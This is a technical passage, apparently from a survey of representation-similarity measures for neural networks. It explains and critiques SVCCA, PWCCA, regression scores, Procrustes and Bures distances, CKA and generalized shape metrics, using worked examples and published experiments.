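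The shortcut assumes that the dataset contains every shifted copy of every image, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge, and that the layers below use only convolution and pooling (which summarises neighbouring responses) with the same wrap-around. Under this symmetry, the covariance between responses at two grid positions depends only on the offset between them. A Fourier transform makes any matrix with this pattern diagonal, so responses at different frequencies are uncorrelated and each frequency forms a separate small problem. In the example, 256 matrices of 64 by 64 replace the single large one. Raghu and colleagues roughly estimate that the computation grows as the matrix size to the power 2.5, which implies that this part needs about 4,000 times less computation.

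The shortcut is exact under the stated conditions, but ordinary datasets do not include every shifted copy of every image, so for them it is an approximation. When Raghu and colleagues checked one channel of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the transformed covariance matrix was still nearly diagonal.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments of 2017

Most experiments in the SVCCA paper used a plain convolutional network and a residual network, both trained on CIFAR-10. In a residual network, shortcuts carry activations past groups of layers.

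Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to test how many directions a layer needs. They trained the convolutional network from two random starts, applied SVCCA to corresponding layers and ranked the matched directions. They then projected a layer's activations onto the top few directions and measured the network's accuracy without retraining it. In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Keeping neurons chosen at random, or those with the highest activations, required far more dimensions to reach the same accuracy.

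The useful directions also drew on many neurons. Raghu and colleagues restricted a layer to its top 20 directions, and accuracy fell when they then kept only the 100 neurons that mattered most for those directions. They inferred that each direction involves at least five neurons on average. They also used the method to compress a network, reducing each of its last five layers to 35% of its original size with hardly any loss of performance. The best directions for compression came from matching each layer with the network's own output scores rather than with a second network.

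These results are good evidence that the layers had many more dimensions than the task required. They are weaker evidence for SVCCA itself, because both comparison sets consisted of individual neurons. The highest-variance directions of a single network might have done as well, and finding them requires neither a second network nor correlations. Kornblith and colleagues later found that two networks shared only a few dimensions, which also suggests that layers have more dimensions than they need.

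The other main finding was that layers near the input reached their final form first and later layers followed, except for the very top layers. Raghu and colleagues found this by saving the networks at many points in training and comparing every layer at each point with every layer of the finished network. A recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, showed a similar pattern when trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text.

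A layer can score high early in training without having learned anything. A first layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels receives 27 numbers from each patch of a colour image. Before the nonlinear function, weighted sums of the outputs of 64 random filters can generally reproduce any weighted sum of those 27 numbers, so mean CCA between the untrained and the finished layer would be 1. Lower layers therefore start with higher scores under any measure that ignores linear maps.

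Another experiment, Freeze Training, avoids this objection because it does not rely on a similarity score. Raghu and colleagues stopped updating the layers one after another, from the input upward, at evenly spaced points in training. This saved computation and, averaged over ten runs, also appeared to improve accuracy on new images. The lower layers of these networks evidently did not need the full training time.

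In 2018, Morcos and colleagues rechecked the order in which layers learn, using recurrent language networks. They compared each layer with its final state by PWCCA, cosine distance and Euclidean distance. All three measures showed lower layers settling first, although cosine and Euclidean distance were much noisier. In a deeper recurrent network, unweighted mean CCA gave noticeably different results from PWCCA. The general pattern holds across several measures and two types of network, but some details depend on how one averages the correlations.

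Results from SVCCA also suggested that two copies of a network trained from different random starts have similar first and last layers but different middle layers. This finding has held up less well, as Kornblith and colleagues found with linear CKA that middle layers have consistent counterparts in other networks. They attribute the low similarity found earlier to limitations of the measures.

### Weighting the directions instead

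A threshold either keeps a direction in full or removes it. Morcos and colleagues thought that SVCCA still failed to separate signal from noise properly, because every direction that passes the threshold counts equally in the average.

Morcos and colleagues tested the idea that layers contain noise by comparing layers at many points in training with the same layers at the end, in both image classifiers and recurrent language networks. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. They then matched the layer early in training with the layer halfway through, and tracked the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched directions. The well-matched directions remained stable, while the others quickly became uncorrelated with the layer. They concluded that the unstable directions are probably noise that the network does not need.

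The experiment shows that networks can perform well while part of a layer keeps changing, but not that the changing part has low variance. PWCCA also depends on its inventors' explicit hypothesis that directions accounting for more of a layer's activations are likely to matter more.

PWCCA starts with the ordinary canonical correlations $\rho_i$ and the matching readouts of one layer, here $X$. Let $h_i$ be the $i$-th canonical readout of $X$, scaled to unit length, and let $x_j$ be the activations of its $j$-th neuron. The weights and the score are

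$$\alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|,\qquad
\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}.$$

The inner product $\langle h_i,x_j\rangle$ measures how much of neuron $j$ lies along the readout $h_i$. Summing its absolute value over all neurons shows how much of the layer the readout accounts for. The corresponding distance is $1-\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}$.

For $X=[3a,b]$ and $W=[3a,c]$, the canonical readouts of $X$ are $a/2$ and $b/2$, with correlations 1 and 0. Since $a$ and $b$ each have a squared length of 4, the weights are

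$$\alpha_1=\langle a/2,\,3a\rangle=6,\qquad \alpha_2=\langle b/2,\,b\rangle=2.$$

The score is therefore $6/8=0.75$, compared with 0.5 for mean CCA. For $X$ and $Z$ both correlations are 1, so the score is 1 whatever the weights. PWCCA penalises $W$ less than mean CCA does but still ranks $Z$ first. It cannot penalise $Z$ for having its variances the wrong way round, because it applies the weights only after computing the correlations.

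Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers of 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. They gave two layers a common signal, rotated it in one of them, and filled the remaining dimensions with weaker, independent noise. As the share of signal dimensions fell, unweighted mean CCA also fell, PWCCA remained largely stable, and SVCCA was in between. The test confirms that the weighting works if noise is weaker than signal, a condition built into the artificial data. Morcos and colleagues justified this assumption with research on network compression, where removing small network weights does little harm.

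### Dependence on the neurons and on the order

Rotating a layer can change its PWCCA score, even though it changes neither the canonical correlations nor the variance of any readout. The PWCCA weights are sums of absolute values over individual neurons, and these sums depend on the direction of the axes. For example, an arrow of length 1 that points along one axis has coordinates 1 and 0, which add up to 1. After a turn of 45 degrees, its length is still 1, but both coordinates are about 0.71 and add up to about 1.41.

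Rotating $X$ does not change its score with $W$, since any rotation of two neurons happens to multiply 6 and 2 by the same factor. The effect appears when the canonical readouts do not lie along the main directions of $X$. Compare $X$ with the layer $[a+b,\;c]$, where the shared readout is a multiple of $a+b$ and the unshared readout of $X$ is a multiple of $a-b$. Both readouts have a weight of about 5.7, so PWCCA is 0.5. Now rotate $X$ so that its two neurons become

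$$\frac{9a+b}{\sqrt{10}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3b-3a}{\sqrt{10}}.$$

The distances between the inputs are unchanged, but the weights are now about 4.5 and 6.3, and the score drops to 0.42. Kornblith and colleagues therefore list PWCCA as not invariant to orthogonal transformations. But reordering the neurons of $X$, reversing their signs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the score.

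The other layer affects PWCCA only through its subspace. Applying any invertible linear map to that layer leaves the score unchanged, so the two layers play different roles and swapping them can change the score. Let $V=[a,3c]$ be another layer that shares the pattern $a$ with $X$ but responds to it only weakly. The canonical correlations between $X$ and $V$ are again 1 and 0. The shared pattern counts for 6 out of 8 when the weights come from $X$, giving a score of 0.75, and for 2 out of 8 when they come from $V$, giving 0.25. Morcos and colleagues say in a footnote that, for this reason, PWCCA gives a pseudo-distance rather than a distance.

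The two scores differ because $V$ contains most of what $X$ responds to, while $X$ lacks most of what $V$ responds to. A study that reports one PWCCA value per pair of layers therefore needs to state which layer supplied the weights. Kornblith and colleagues tested PWCCA in both orders and added the results, which for $X$ and $V$ amounts to an average of 0.5.

### Squaring gives linear regression

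The dependence on neurons disappears if one squares the inner products instead of taking their absolute values, because a rotation preserves the sum of squared coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the correlations as well turns PWCCA into the linear regression score from the first section:

$$\frac{\sum_i\alpha'_i\rho_i^2}{\sum_i\alpha'_i}=R^2_{\mathrm{LR}},\qquad
\alpha'_i=\sum_j\langle h_i,x_j\rangle^2.$$

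The result holds when $X$ is no wider than $Y$. In that case the canonical readouts span all of $X$, and each neuron is the sum of its parts along them:

$$x_j=\sum_i\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\,h_i.$$

We can now predict these neurons from $Y$ by regression. Each readout $h_i$ correlates only with its own partner in $Y$, so the regression explains a fraction $\rho_i^2$ of its variance. The explained parts of different readouts are uncorrelated, so the explained variance of neuron $j$ is $\sum_i\rho_i^2\langle h_i,x_j\rangle^2$. Summing this over the neurons gives the numerator, and the denominator is the total variance of $X$.

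For $X$ and $W$ the squared weights are 36 and 4, and the score is 0.9. The table compares the scores so far for the three candidate layers.

| Score | $X$ and $Z$ | $X$ and $W$ | $X$ and $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent threshold | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 85 per cent threshold | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA, weights from $X$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PWCCA, weights from the other layer | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
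| Regression, predicting $X$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Regression, predicting the other layer | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Regression is asymmetric too, but it is unaffected by rotations of either layer, and its score is simply the share of variance explained. The absolute values in PWCCA don't seem to add anything to this. Kornblith and colleagues prefer linear CKA to both because its weighting is symmetric and it doesn't require a matrix decomposition.

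Not all papers define the PWCCA weights the same way. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines the weight of a canonical readout as the sum of its absolute values over the inputs, with no reference to the neurons. If the readouts have unit length, as in the 2018 definition, this gives $a/2$ and $b/2$ equal weights, and the score for $X$ and $W$ is 0.5, the same as mean CCA.

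### The 2018 experiments

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to study when networks with different random starts learn similar layers. In their experiment with true and shuffled labels, described earlier, late layers were more similar among the networks trained on true labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise its training images, because the labels follow no rule that applies to new images. In the late layers, two such networks were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on true labels. The early layers were equally similar in every comparison, presumably because any image classifier must first detect edges and other simple features. All the networks produced very similar outputs on the training images, but only those trained on true labels did so on test images.

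Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with unweighted mean CCA and SVCCA, and both showed the same broad pattern. Unweighted CCA did not show the true-label networks becoming more similar in the last two layers, and both measures gave larger distances between networks in the early layers. Morcos and colleagues count these differences as failures of the older measures. But nobody knows the correct distance between two trained layers, so the differences alone do not establish that PWCCA is more accurate.

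In a second experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five convolutional networks at 13 widths, from a quarter of the standard number of filters to seven times the standard. Wider networks developed more similar layers. As width increased, the average distance fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 in trained networks, but only from about 0.67 to 0.63 in networks with random weights, so most of the effect came from training. Cosine and Euclidean distances did not reveal this effect of width.

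Across these networks, the correlation between PWCCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggested that similarity between copies of a network, measured on training data alone, might predict its accuracy on new data. But the networks varied in width, and wider networks were more accurate and their copies were more alike. This would produce a strong correlation even if similarity did not predict accuracy among networks of the same width.

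The effect of width is the best supported of the 2018 findings. Kornblith and colleagues trained their own networks, compared them with linear CKA and found that wider networks have more similar layers. The scores approached 1 as width increased, and early layers reached that level at smaller widths than later ones. Networks also tended to be more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network.

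The third experiment compared the eighth layer across 200 networks with the same design but different random starts and learning rates. The distances grouped the networks into five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four. All the networks had fitted the training data about equally well, and many had similar test accuracy. An earlier study, also led by Morcos, had grouped the same networks by how well they kept working as more and more of their filters were deleted. The two sets of clusters agreed almost perfectly. Because the deletion test doesn't compare activation matrices, this agreement is useful support for the grouping, but it doesn't check the distances between the groups.

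### Later use

Both measures were designed for networks that are small by current standards, and CKA has since replaced them for many purposes. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of whether models forget data their developers try to remove, describes SVCCA as largely superseded by CKA for comparing networks with different random initializations, but repeats its analysis with SVCCA as a check. SVCCA and CKA gave similar profiles across the layers, but SVCCA scored independently retrained models as less alike in the last two layers.

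PWCCA remains in use partly because it has no threshold to set. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses it for that reason when relating speech model layers to properties of the speech, and notes that researchers have not agreed on a preferred CCA variant.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, applied a version of SVCCA to attention heads, the Transformer components that move information between words. They recorded each head's activations while language models answered 400 reasoning questions, reduced them at the 99 per cent threshold and computed the canonical correlations between every pair of heads. They then summed $\operatorname{atanh}(\rho_i)$ instead of taking the mean correlation. This function rises steeply near 1, so a correlation of 0.99 counts nearly five times as much as one of 0.5. They built a network of heads by linking the most similar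 quarter of all pairs. In six models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, tighter local clusters and shorter paths between heads were associated with better performance on the questions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum also depends on how many directions survive the threshold. Two heads with varied activity can therefore score higher than two heads that match more closely in fewer directions.

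*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) compares embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. It replaces SVCCA's variance threshold with a fixed number of directions, 64 or 128. It fits the retained directions and the canonical weights on 10,000 texts, then checks the correlations on 2,000 others to guard against matches that exist only in the fitted sample. The correlations were high for every pair of models, which indicates that these models share many linear signals among their high-variance directions.

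Another study of language models, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), keeps 90 per cent of the variance and reports the first canonical correlation as its main result and the mean as a secondary one. The largest direction of $X$ accounts for exactly 90 per cent of the variance, so this rule would reduce $X$ to the single pattern $a$. The first canonical correlation between this reduced $X$ and $W$ would be 1, even though $W$ does not distinguish day from night.

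## Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation ignores how much variance each direction in a layer explains. SVCCA accounts for variance with a threshold, and PWCCA does so with weights. Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after one layer is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. Rotations and reflections preserve variance, so this distance reflects it without a threshold or weights.

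Peter Schönemann solved the underlying matrix problem in *Psychometrika* in 1966. The method is named after Procrustes, a bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. Researchers who compare networks were slow to adopt the method. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, point out that the SVCCA and PWCCA papers do not mention it and that Kornblith and colleagues covered it only in an appendix. A 2017 study of word embeddings (numerical representations of words) had already used it and preferred it to CCA.

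### Finding the best rotation

For two centred activation matrices of equal width, the distance is

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|_F.$$

There are infinitely many rotations to choose from, but nobody has to search through them. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix $M$ equals the trace of $M^\top M$, the sum of its diagonal entries. Expanding the square gives

$$\|X-YQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top YQ),$$

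where $\|YQ\|_F$ has become $\|Y\|_F$ because a rotation preserves lengths. Only the last term depends on $Q$. It adds up the inner products between each neuron of $X$ and the neuron in the same position after the rotation of $Y$, so the best rotation is the one that makes this total as large as possible.

Now take the singular value decomposition of the cross-product, $X^\top Y=USV^\top$, with singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ on the diagonal of $S$. Moving a factor from the front of a product to the back leaves the trace unchanged, so

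$$\mathrm{tr}(USV^\top Q)=\mathrm{tr}(S\,V^\top QU)=\sum_i\sigma_iR_{ii},\qquad R=V^\top QU.$$

$R$ is a product of orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal itself. Its columns have length 1, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum cannot exceed $\sum_i\sigma_i$. It reaches that value when $R$ is the identity, which happens when $Q=VU^\top$. The maximum is therefore the nuclear norm of $X^\top Y$, and the squared distance is

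$$d^2(X,Y)=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*.$$

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives a similar derivation. The formula for mean CCA also contains a nuclear norm, but it uses whitened layers, while the Procrustes distance keeps the layers' variances.

In the worked example, $X=[3a,b]$ and $Z=[a,3b]$, and each pattern has a squared length of 4. The cross-product $X^\top Z$ has 12 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so its nuclear norm is 24 and $d^2=40+40-48=32$. The best $Q$ is the identity, so no rotation brings $Z$ closer to $X$. Swapping the neurons of $Z$ would match its strong neuron with the strong neuron of $X$, but it would increase the squared distance to 80 because one of these neurons separates day from night and the other separates cats from trucks.

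For $X$ and $W=[3a,c]$, the cross-product has 36 in the first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so $d^2=80-72=8$. This is the squared distance between the weak neurons $b$ and $c$, since the strong neurons match exactly. $W$ is therefore the closer match to $X$, which reverses the mean CCA ranking.

### Keeping or removing overall size

The distance $d$ depends on the overall size of a layer's activations. Doubling every activation in $X$ gives a layer at a distance of 6.3 from $X$, although the arrangement of the inputs is the same. Size can also produce odd rankings. The layer $V=[a,3c]$, which shares with $X$ only a weak response to $a$, has a squared distance of 56 from $X$. A layer with no activity has a squared distance of 40, so $d$ ranks it as more similar to $X$ than $V$ is.

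Dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm before computing $d$ removes the effect of size and gives the normalised distance. The angular distance $\theta$ also ignores size, and is the smallest angle between the two matrices, read as long vectors, after the best rotation:

$$\cos\theta(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F},\qquad d_{\text{norm}}^2=2-2\cos\theta.$$

The aligned cosine $\cos\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, so the angle runs from 0 to 90 degrees and the normalised distance from 0 to about 1.41. Both rise as the cosine falls, so they rank candidates in the same order. For $X$ and $Z$, the cosine is $24/40=0.6$ and the angle is 53.1 degrees. For $X$ and $W$, the cosine is 0.9 and the angle is 25.8 degrees.

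*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) traces these versions to the statistical theory of shape, which David Kendall developed from the 1970s. Kendall defined the shape of a set of landmark points as what remains after ignoring position, rotation and overall size. For neural networks, the landmarks are the inputs. Traditional shape theory treats a figure and its mirror image as different, but a measure for networks has to ignore reflections too, because reordering the neurons can reflect the points. For example, swapping the two neurons of $X$ reflects the rectangle of inputs across a diagonal line.

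Papers use the name "Procrustes distance" for different versions. Harvey and colleagues use it for the version that keeps size, and call the angle the "Riemannian shape distance". Khosla and Williams use it for the normalised version, and Ding and colleagues use it for the square of the normalised version, which ranges from 0 to 2. All of the versions are sensitive to rescaling a single neuron.

### Layers of different widths

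Unlike the original definition, the closed form does not require equal widths. If $X$ has 500 neurons and $Y$ has 1,000, then $X^\top Y$ is a 500 by 1,000 matrix, and its nuclear norm is still defined.

The result is the same as padding the narrower layer with columns of zeros and then finding the best rotation in the larger space. The extra columns add only zeros to the cross-product, so they change neither its singular values nor the norms of the layers. The other common approach, reducing the wider layer to its main directions, can give a different answer because it may discard variance.

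The squared distance between $X$ and the single-neuron layer $[3a]$ is $40+36-72=4$, which is the squared activation of the missing neuron $b$. The angle between the two layers is 18.4 degrees in both directions, and their mean CCA is 1.

### The same distance without a rotation

Harvey and colleagues show that Procrustes distance, like CKA, can be computed from similarities between inputs, without aligning any neurons. Let $K_X=XX^\top$ and $K_Y=YY^\top$ be the tables of dot products between inputs. The Bures distance, which physicists and statisticians use to compare matrices of this kind, is

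$$B^2(K_X,K_Y)=\mathrm{tr}\,K_X+\mathrm{tr}\,K_Y-2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2}\big)^{1/2},$$

and for centred layers it equals the Procrustes distance $d(X,Y)$.

The first two terms match at once, since $\mathrm{tr}\,XX^\top=\|X\|_F^2$. For the last term, the singular values of $X^\top Y$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $X^\top YY^\top X$. Moving a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, so the three products

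$$X^\top K_YX,\qquad K_XK_Y,\qquad K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2}$$

all have the same ones. Adding up their square roots gives $\|X^\top Y\|_*$ from the first product and the last term of the Bures formula from the third.

We can check this on the example, where $K_X$ has eigenvalue 36 along the pattern $a$ and 4 along $b$, while $K_Z$ has 4 along $a$ and 36 along $b$. Because the two tables share the same eigenvectors, the squared Bures distance is the sum of squared differences between the square roots of their matching eigenvalues. That gives $(6-2)^2+(2-6)^2=32$, as before.

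The Procrustes distance between two layers is therefore zero exactly when the distance between every pair of inputs is the same in both. The equivalence also shows that normalised Bures similarity, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2020 for comparing networks, is the same as the aligned cosine $\cos\theta$. Mathematicians had already proved that the Bures distance and the corresponding angle are metrics, so the Procrustes versions are metrics too, even between layers of different widths.

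This form also makes very wide layers easier to handle. As a layer gains neurons of the same general kind, each entry of $K_X$ divided by the number of neurons approaches a fixed average, so a suitably scaled distance approaches a fixed value. This would be much harder to show by picturing a rotation in infinitely many dimensions.

### Why large directions dominate CKA more

Linear CKA and the angular Procrustes distance ignore the same transformations, and both prefer $W$ to $Z$ in the worked example. But CKA gives 0.22 for $Z$ and 0.99 for $W$, a much wider gap than between the aligned cosines of 0.6 and 0.9. The reason is visible when the two formulas stand side by side:

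$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F},\qquad
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}.$$

Both numerators depend only on the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the cross-product. The nuclear norm sums them, while the squared Frobenius norm sums their squares, which increases the share of the largest. When $X$ is compared with itself, the singular values are 36 and 4, so the pattern $a$ supplies 90 per cent of the Procrustes total and $b$ 10 per cent. After squaring, the shares are 98.8 and 1.2 per cent. $W$ has an unrelated pattern of equal strength in place of $b$, which lowers the aligned cosine by 0.1 but CKA by only 0.012.

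The two scores can also rank candidate layers differently. Another candidate, $[3a,2b]$, contains both patterns of $X$ but responds twice as strongly as $X$ to the time of day.

| Candidate | Mean CCA | Procrustes $d^2$ | Aligned cosine | Angle | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z=[a,3b]$ | 1 | 32 | 0.60 | 53.1° | 0.22 |
| $W=[3a,c]$ | 0.5 | 8 | 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.99 |
| $[3a,2b]$ | 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 15.3° | 0.95 |

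Procrustes distance ranks $[3a,2b]$ first, while CKA ranks $W$ first, even though $W$ has lost all information about the time of day. This is because CKA penalizes an error in the weak pattern less than a moderate change in the balance between the two patterns.

Harvey and colleagues worked out how far the scores can drift apart. If $r$ and $r'$ are the numbers of directions in which the two layers vary, then

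$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{rr'}}\;\le\;\cos^2\theta\;\le\;\min(r,r')\,\mathrm{CKA}.$$

For two layers with 100 directions each, a CKA of 0.9 is compatible with any squared cosine from 0.009 to 1, so the bounds are almost uninformative for layers of realistic size. In simulations with random matrices, Harvey and colleagues found that CKA and the aligned cosine could differ by a factor of two or three. They conclude that one score cannot replace the other.

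To test the effect of small directions, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a Transformer language model, starting with those of lowest variance. They compared what remained with the original layer. After such a deletion, the aligned cosine is the square root of the share of variance that remains, and CKA is the square root of the remaining share of *squared* variances. For example, reducing $X$ to $[3a]$ lowers the cosine to 0.95 but CKA only to 0.994.

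They used the distance between networks trained from different random starts as a baseline. They had to delete 97 per cent of the directions before the CKA distance exceeded this baseline, compared with about 85 per cent for Procrustes. With 97 per cent deleted, a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether sentences were positive or negative had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The result agrees with the algebra, but the two percentages don't reflect only sensitivity to small directions, because each also depends on the baseline distance under that measure.

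CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions, which is an advantage if they are mostly noise. Procrustes distance is stricter than CKA. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar linear readouts on average, but the converse does not hold.

### Procrustes distance as a training loss

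A score that compares two layers can also serve as a training target. In knowledge distillation, developers train a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Some methods match only the networks' outputs, while others also match their hidden layers. The teacher's hidden layers are usually wider, so many of these methods learn an extra linear map from the student's layer to the teacher's. *Knowledge Distillation through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment* (Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the closed form of Procrustes distance, which handles unequal widths without an extra map.

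They argue that a learned map is too permissive. If it can stretch some directions and shrink others, the student can reach zero loss without reproducing the teacher's arrangement of inputs, just as $Z$ can reproduce $X$ through a linear map. Their theoretical case against CKA is weaker. They construct two layers with a small CKA loss and different tables of dot products, but the layers differ only by a constant shift and a change of scale. Centring and normalising would remove both differences, so the normalised Procrustes distance would also be zero.

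A simulation by Bhattarai and colleagues gives better evidence. The teacher's layer consisted of 22,026 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, all nearly perpendicular to one another, and the student's layer had only 500 dimensions. The researchers adjusted the student's vectors directly to reduce each loss in turn, then estimated how many were still nearly perpendicular. Minimising Procrustes distance preserved many more than minimising the CKA loss, which left considerably fewer even when the loss was close to zero. Minimising the plain difference between the two tables of dot products worked about as well as minimising Procrustes distance, but less steadily.

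The main experiments used the large version of BERT as the teacher and a cut-down copy of the smaller version as the student. The tasks were CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same). The table shows results from matching one hidden layer in each network. CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

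| What the student learned from | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 51.0 | 61.7 | 81.6 |
| Labels, teacher's outputs, CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| Labels, teacher's outputs, Procrustes | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
| Teacher's outputs, CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.1 |
| Teacher's outputs, Procrustes | 51.0 | 63.4 | 79.1 |
| CKA only | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.3 |
| Procrustes only | 11.9 | 56.3 | 68.3 |

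Procrustes distance beat CKA on all three tasks with labels but lost on all three without them. Matching hidden layers alone failed with either measure, because that loss contains no information about which answer the student should give.

Some of these differences are small. The RTE figures look like fractions of 277, the number of sentence pairs in that task's standard development set. If so, the 1.1-point lead over CKA amounts to three pairs. Bhattarai and colleagues report that the Procrustes gains are statistically significant, but the test they describe compares each student with the one trained only on labels, not with the CKA student.

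Matching all the layers raised the Procrustes student to 56.0 on CoLA and 68.2 on RTE, compared with 50.2 and 63.0 for an earlier CKA method. MiniLMv2, which matches the teacher's patterns of attention between words, scored higher on RTE, at 69.2, and tied on MRPC.

Bhattarai and colleagues also distilled a text-generating OPT model with 13 billion parameters into a student with 1.3 billion. They scored the student's responses to instructions from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers. Students trained with Procrustes distance scored 0.11, 0.02 and 0.03 points higher on three test sets than those trained with CKA. On two of the sets, both scored higher than students trained by matching only outputs, by about 1 and 2 points, so most of the gain there came from matching a hidden layer rather than from the choice of measure.

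The same idea is used in image matching, where a network describes small patches of an image so that software can find the same spot in another. *CLIDD* (2026) trains compact networks with a Procrustes loss because their descriptions are shorter than the teacher network's. It first compresses the teacher's descriptions with a singular value decomposition, then finds the best orthogonal alignment. To save time, it compresses them once per batch of images rather than once per image.

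## Generalized shape metrics

Orthogonal Procrustes distance treats a layer and its rotated or reflected copies as the same. Researchers who think individual neurons matter need a stricter rule for which layers count as the same, and those who accept the argument from the next layer's weights need a looser one. In 2021, Williams and colleagues showed how to build a true distance for a range of such rules. They built on Kendall's theory of shape, which ignores position, size and rotation.

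### From a figure to its shape

Kendall's theory normalises each figure separately, centring it to remove position and then dividing by its Frobenius norm to remove size. The result is called a pre-shape. For the reference layer $X=[3a,b]$, the pre-shape is $X/\sqrt{40}$.

Rotation needs different treatment because there is no standard orientation for all figures. The theory instead aligns pre-shapes in pairs, as Procrustes distance does.

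Generalized shape metrics keep these two steps but leave the details open:

- A feature map $\phi$ turns each activation matrix $X$ into a matrix $X^\phi$ in a common space, with $m$ rows and $p$ columns. It can centre, rescale or whiten the layer, and it brings layers of different widths to the same number of columns.
- A set $G$ contains the alignments, which are the transformations that one may apply to one layer to match it to the other.

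Two layers are equivalent if some alignment in $G$ turns one feature matrix into the other. Small changes to $G$ can greatly change the distances between layers. If $G$ contains rotations but not reflections, as in Kendall's theory, the angle between $X$ and its reordered copy is 36.9 degrees, larger than the 25.8 degrees between $X$ and $W$.

### The two propositions

The first proposition concerns ordinary Euclidean distance. If $G$ is a group of linear isometries, then

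$$d(X,Y)=\min_{T\in G}\|X^\phi-Y^\phi T\|_F$$

is a metric. The second concerns angles. If the feature map also gives every matrix a Frobenius norm of 1, then

$$\theta(X,Y)=\min_{T\in G}\arccos\langle X^\phi,\,Y^\phi T\rangle$$

is a metric too. The inner product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results.

An isometry is a transformation that preserves the distance between any two matrices. The linear isometries on columns are the orthogonal transformations, so $G$ can contain all of them or only some, such as the reorderings of neurons.

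A group of transformations includes the one that changes nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. Rotations of at most 10 degrees fail the last condition, because two of them can add up to 20 degrees. If $G$ contained only these rotations, $X$ would be at distance zero from a copy turned by 10 degrees, and that copy would be at distance zero from one turned by 20 degrees. But the distance from $X$ to the second copy would be positive, which violates the triangle inequality.

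### Why the minimum is still a distance

Williams and colleagues prove both propositions at once. Let $g$ be the underlying distance, Euclidean or angular, and let $h$ be its minimum over the alignments. $X$, $Y$ and $M$ now stand for the feature matrices. Let $T_{XY}$ be the alignment that brings $Y$ closest to $X$, so that $h(X,Y)=g(X,\,YT_{XY})$. Since $g$ is zero only for identical matrices, $h(X,Y)$ is zero exactly when $X=YT_{XY}$, which means that the layers are equivalent.

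For symmetry, apply the inverse of $T_{XY}$ to both matrices:

$$h(X,Y)=g(X,\,YT_{XY})=g(XT_{XY}^{-1},\,Y)=g(Y,\,XT_{XY}^{-1})\ge h(Y,X).$$

The second equality holds because $T_{XY}^{-1}$ is an isometry. This inverse is also in $G$, since $G$ is a group. The minimum defining $h(Y,X)$ is therefore taken over a set that includes $T_{XY}^{-1}$, so $h(Y,X) \le h(X,Y)$. Exchanging $X$ and $Y$ gives the opposite inequality, so $h(X,Y) = h(Y,X)$.

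For the triangle inequality, take a third layer $M$. One way to align $Y$ with $X$ is to align $Y$ with $M$ first and then apply the transformation that aligns $M$ with $X$. This combined alignment belongs to the group, but it may not be the best one, so

$$\begin{aligned}
h(X,Y)&\le g(X,\;YT_{MY}T_{XM})\\
&\le g(X,\;MT_{XM})+g(MT_{XM},\;YT_{MY}T_{XM})\\
&=g(X,\;MT_{XM})+g(M,\;YT_{MY})\\
&=h(X,M)+h(M,Y).
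\end{aligned}$$

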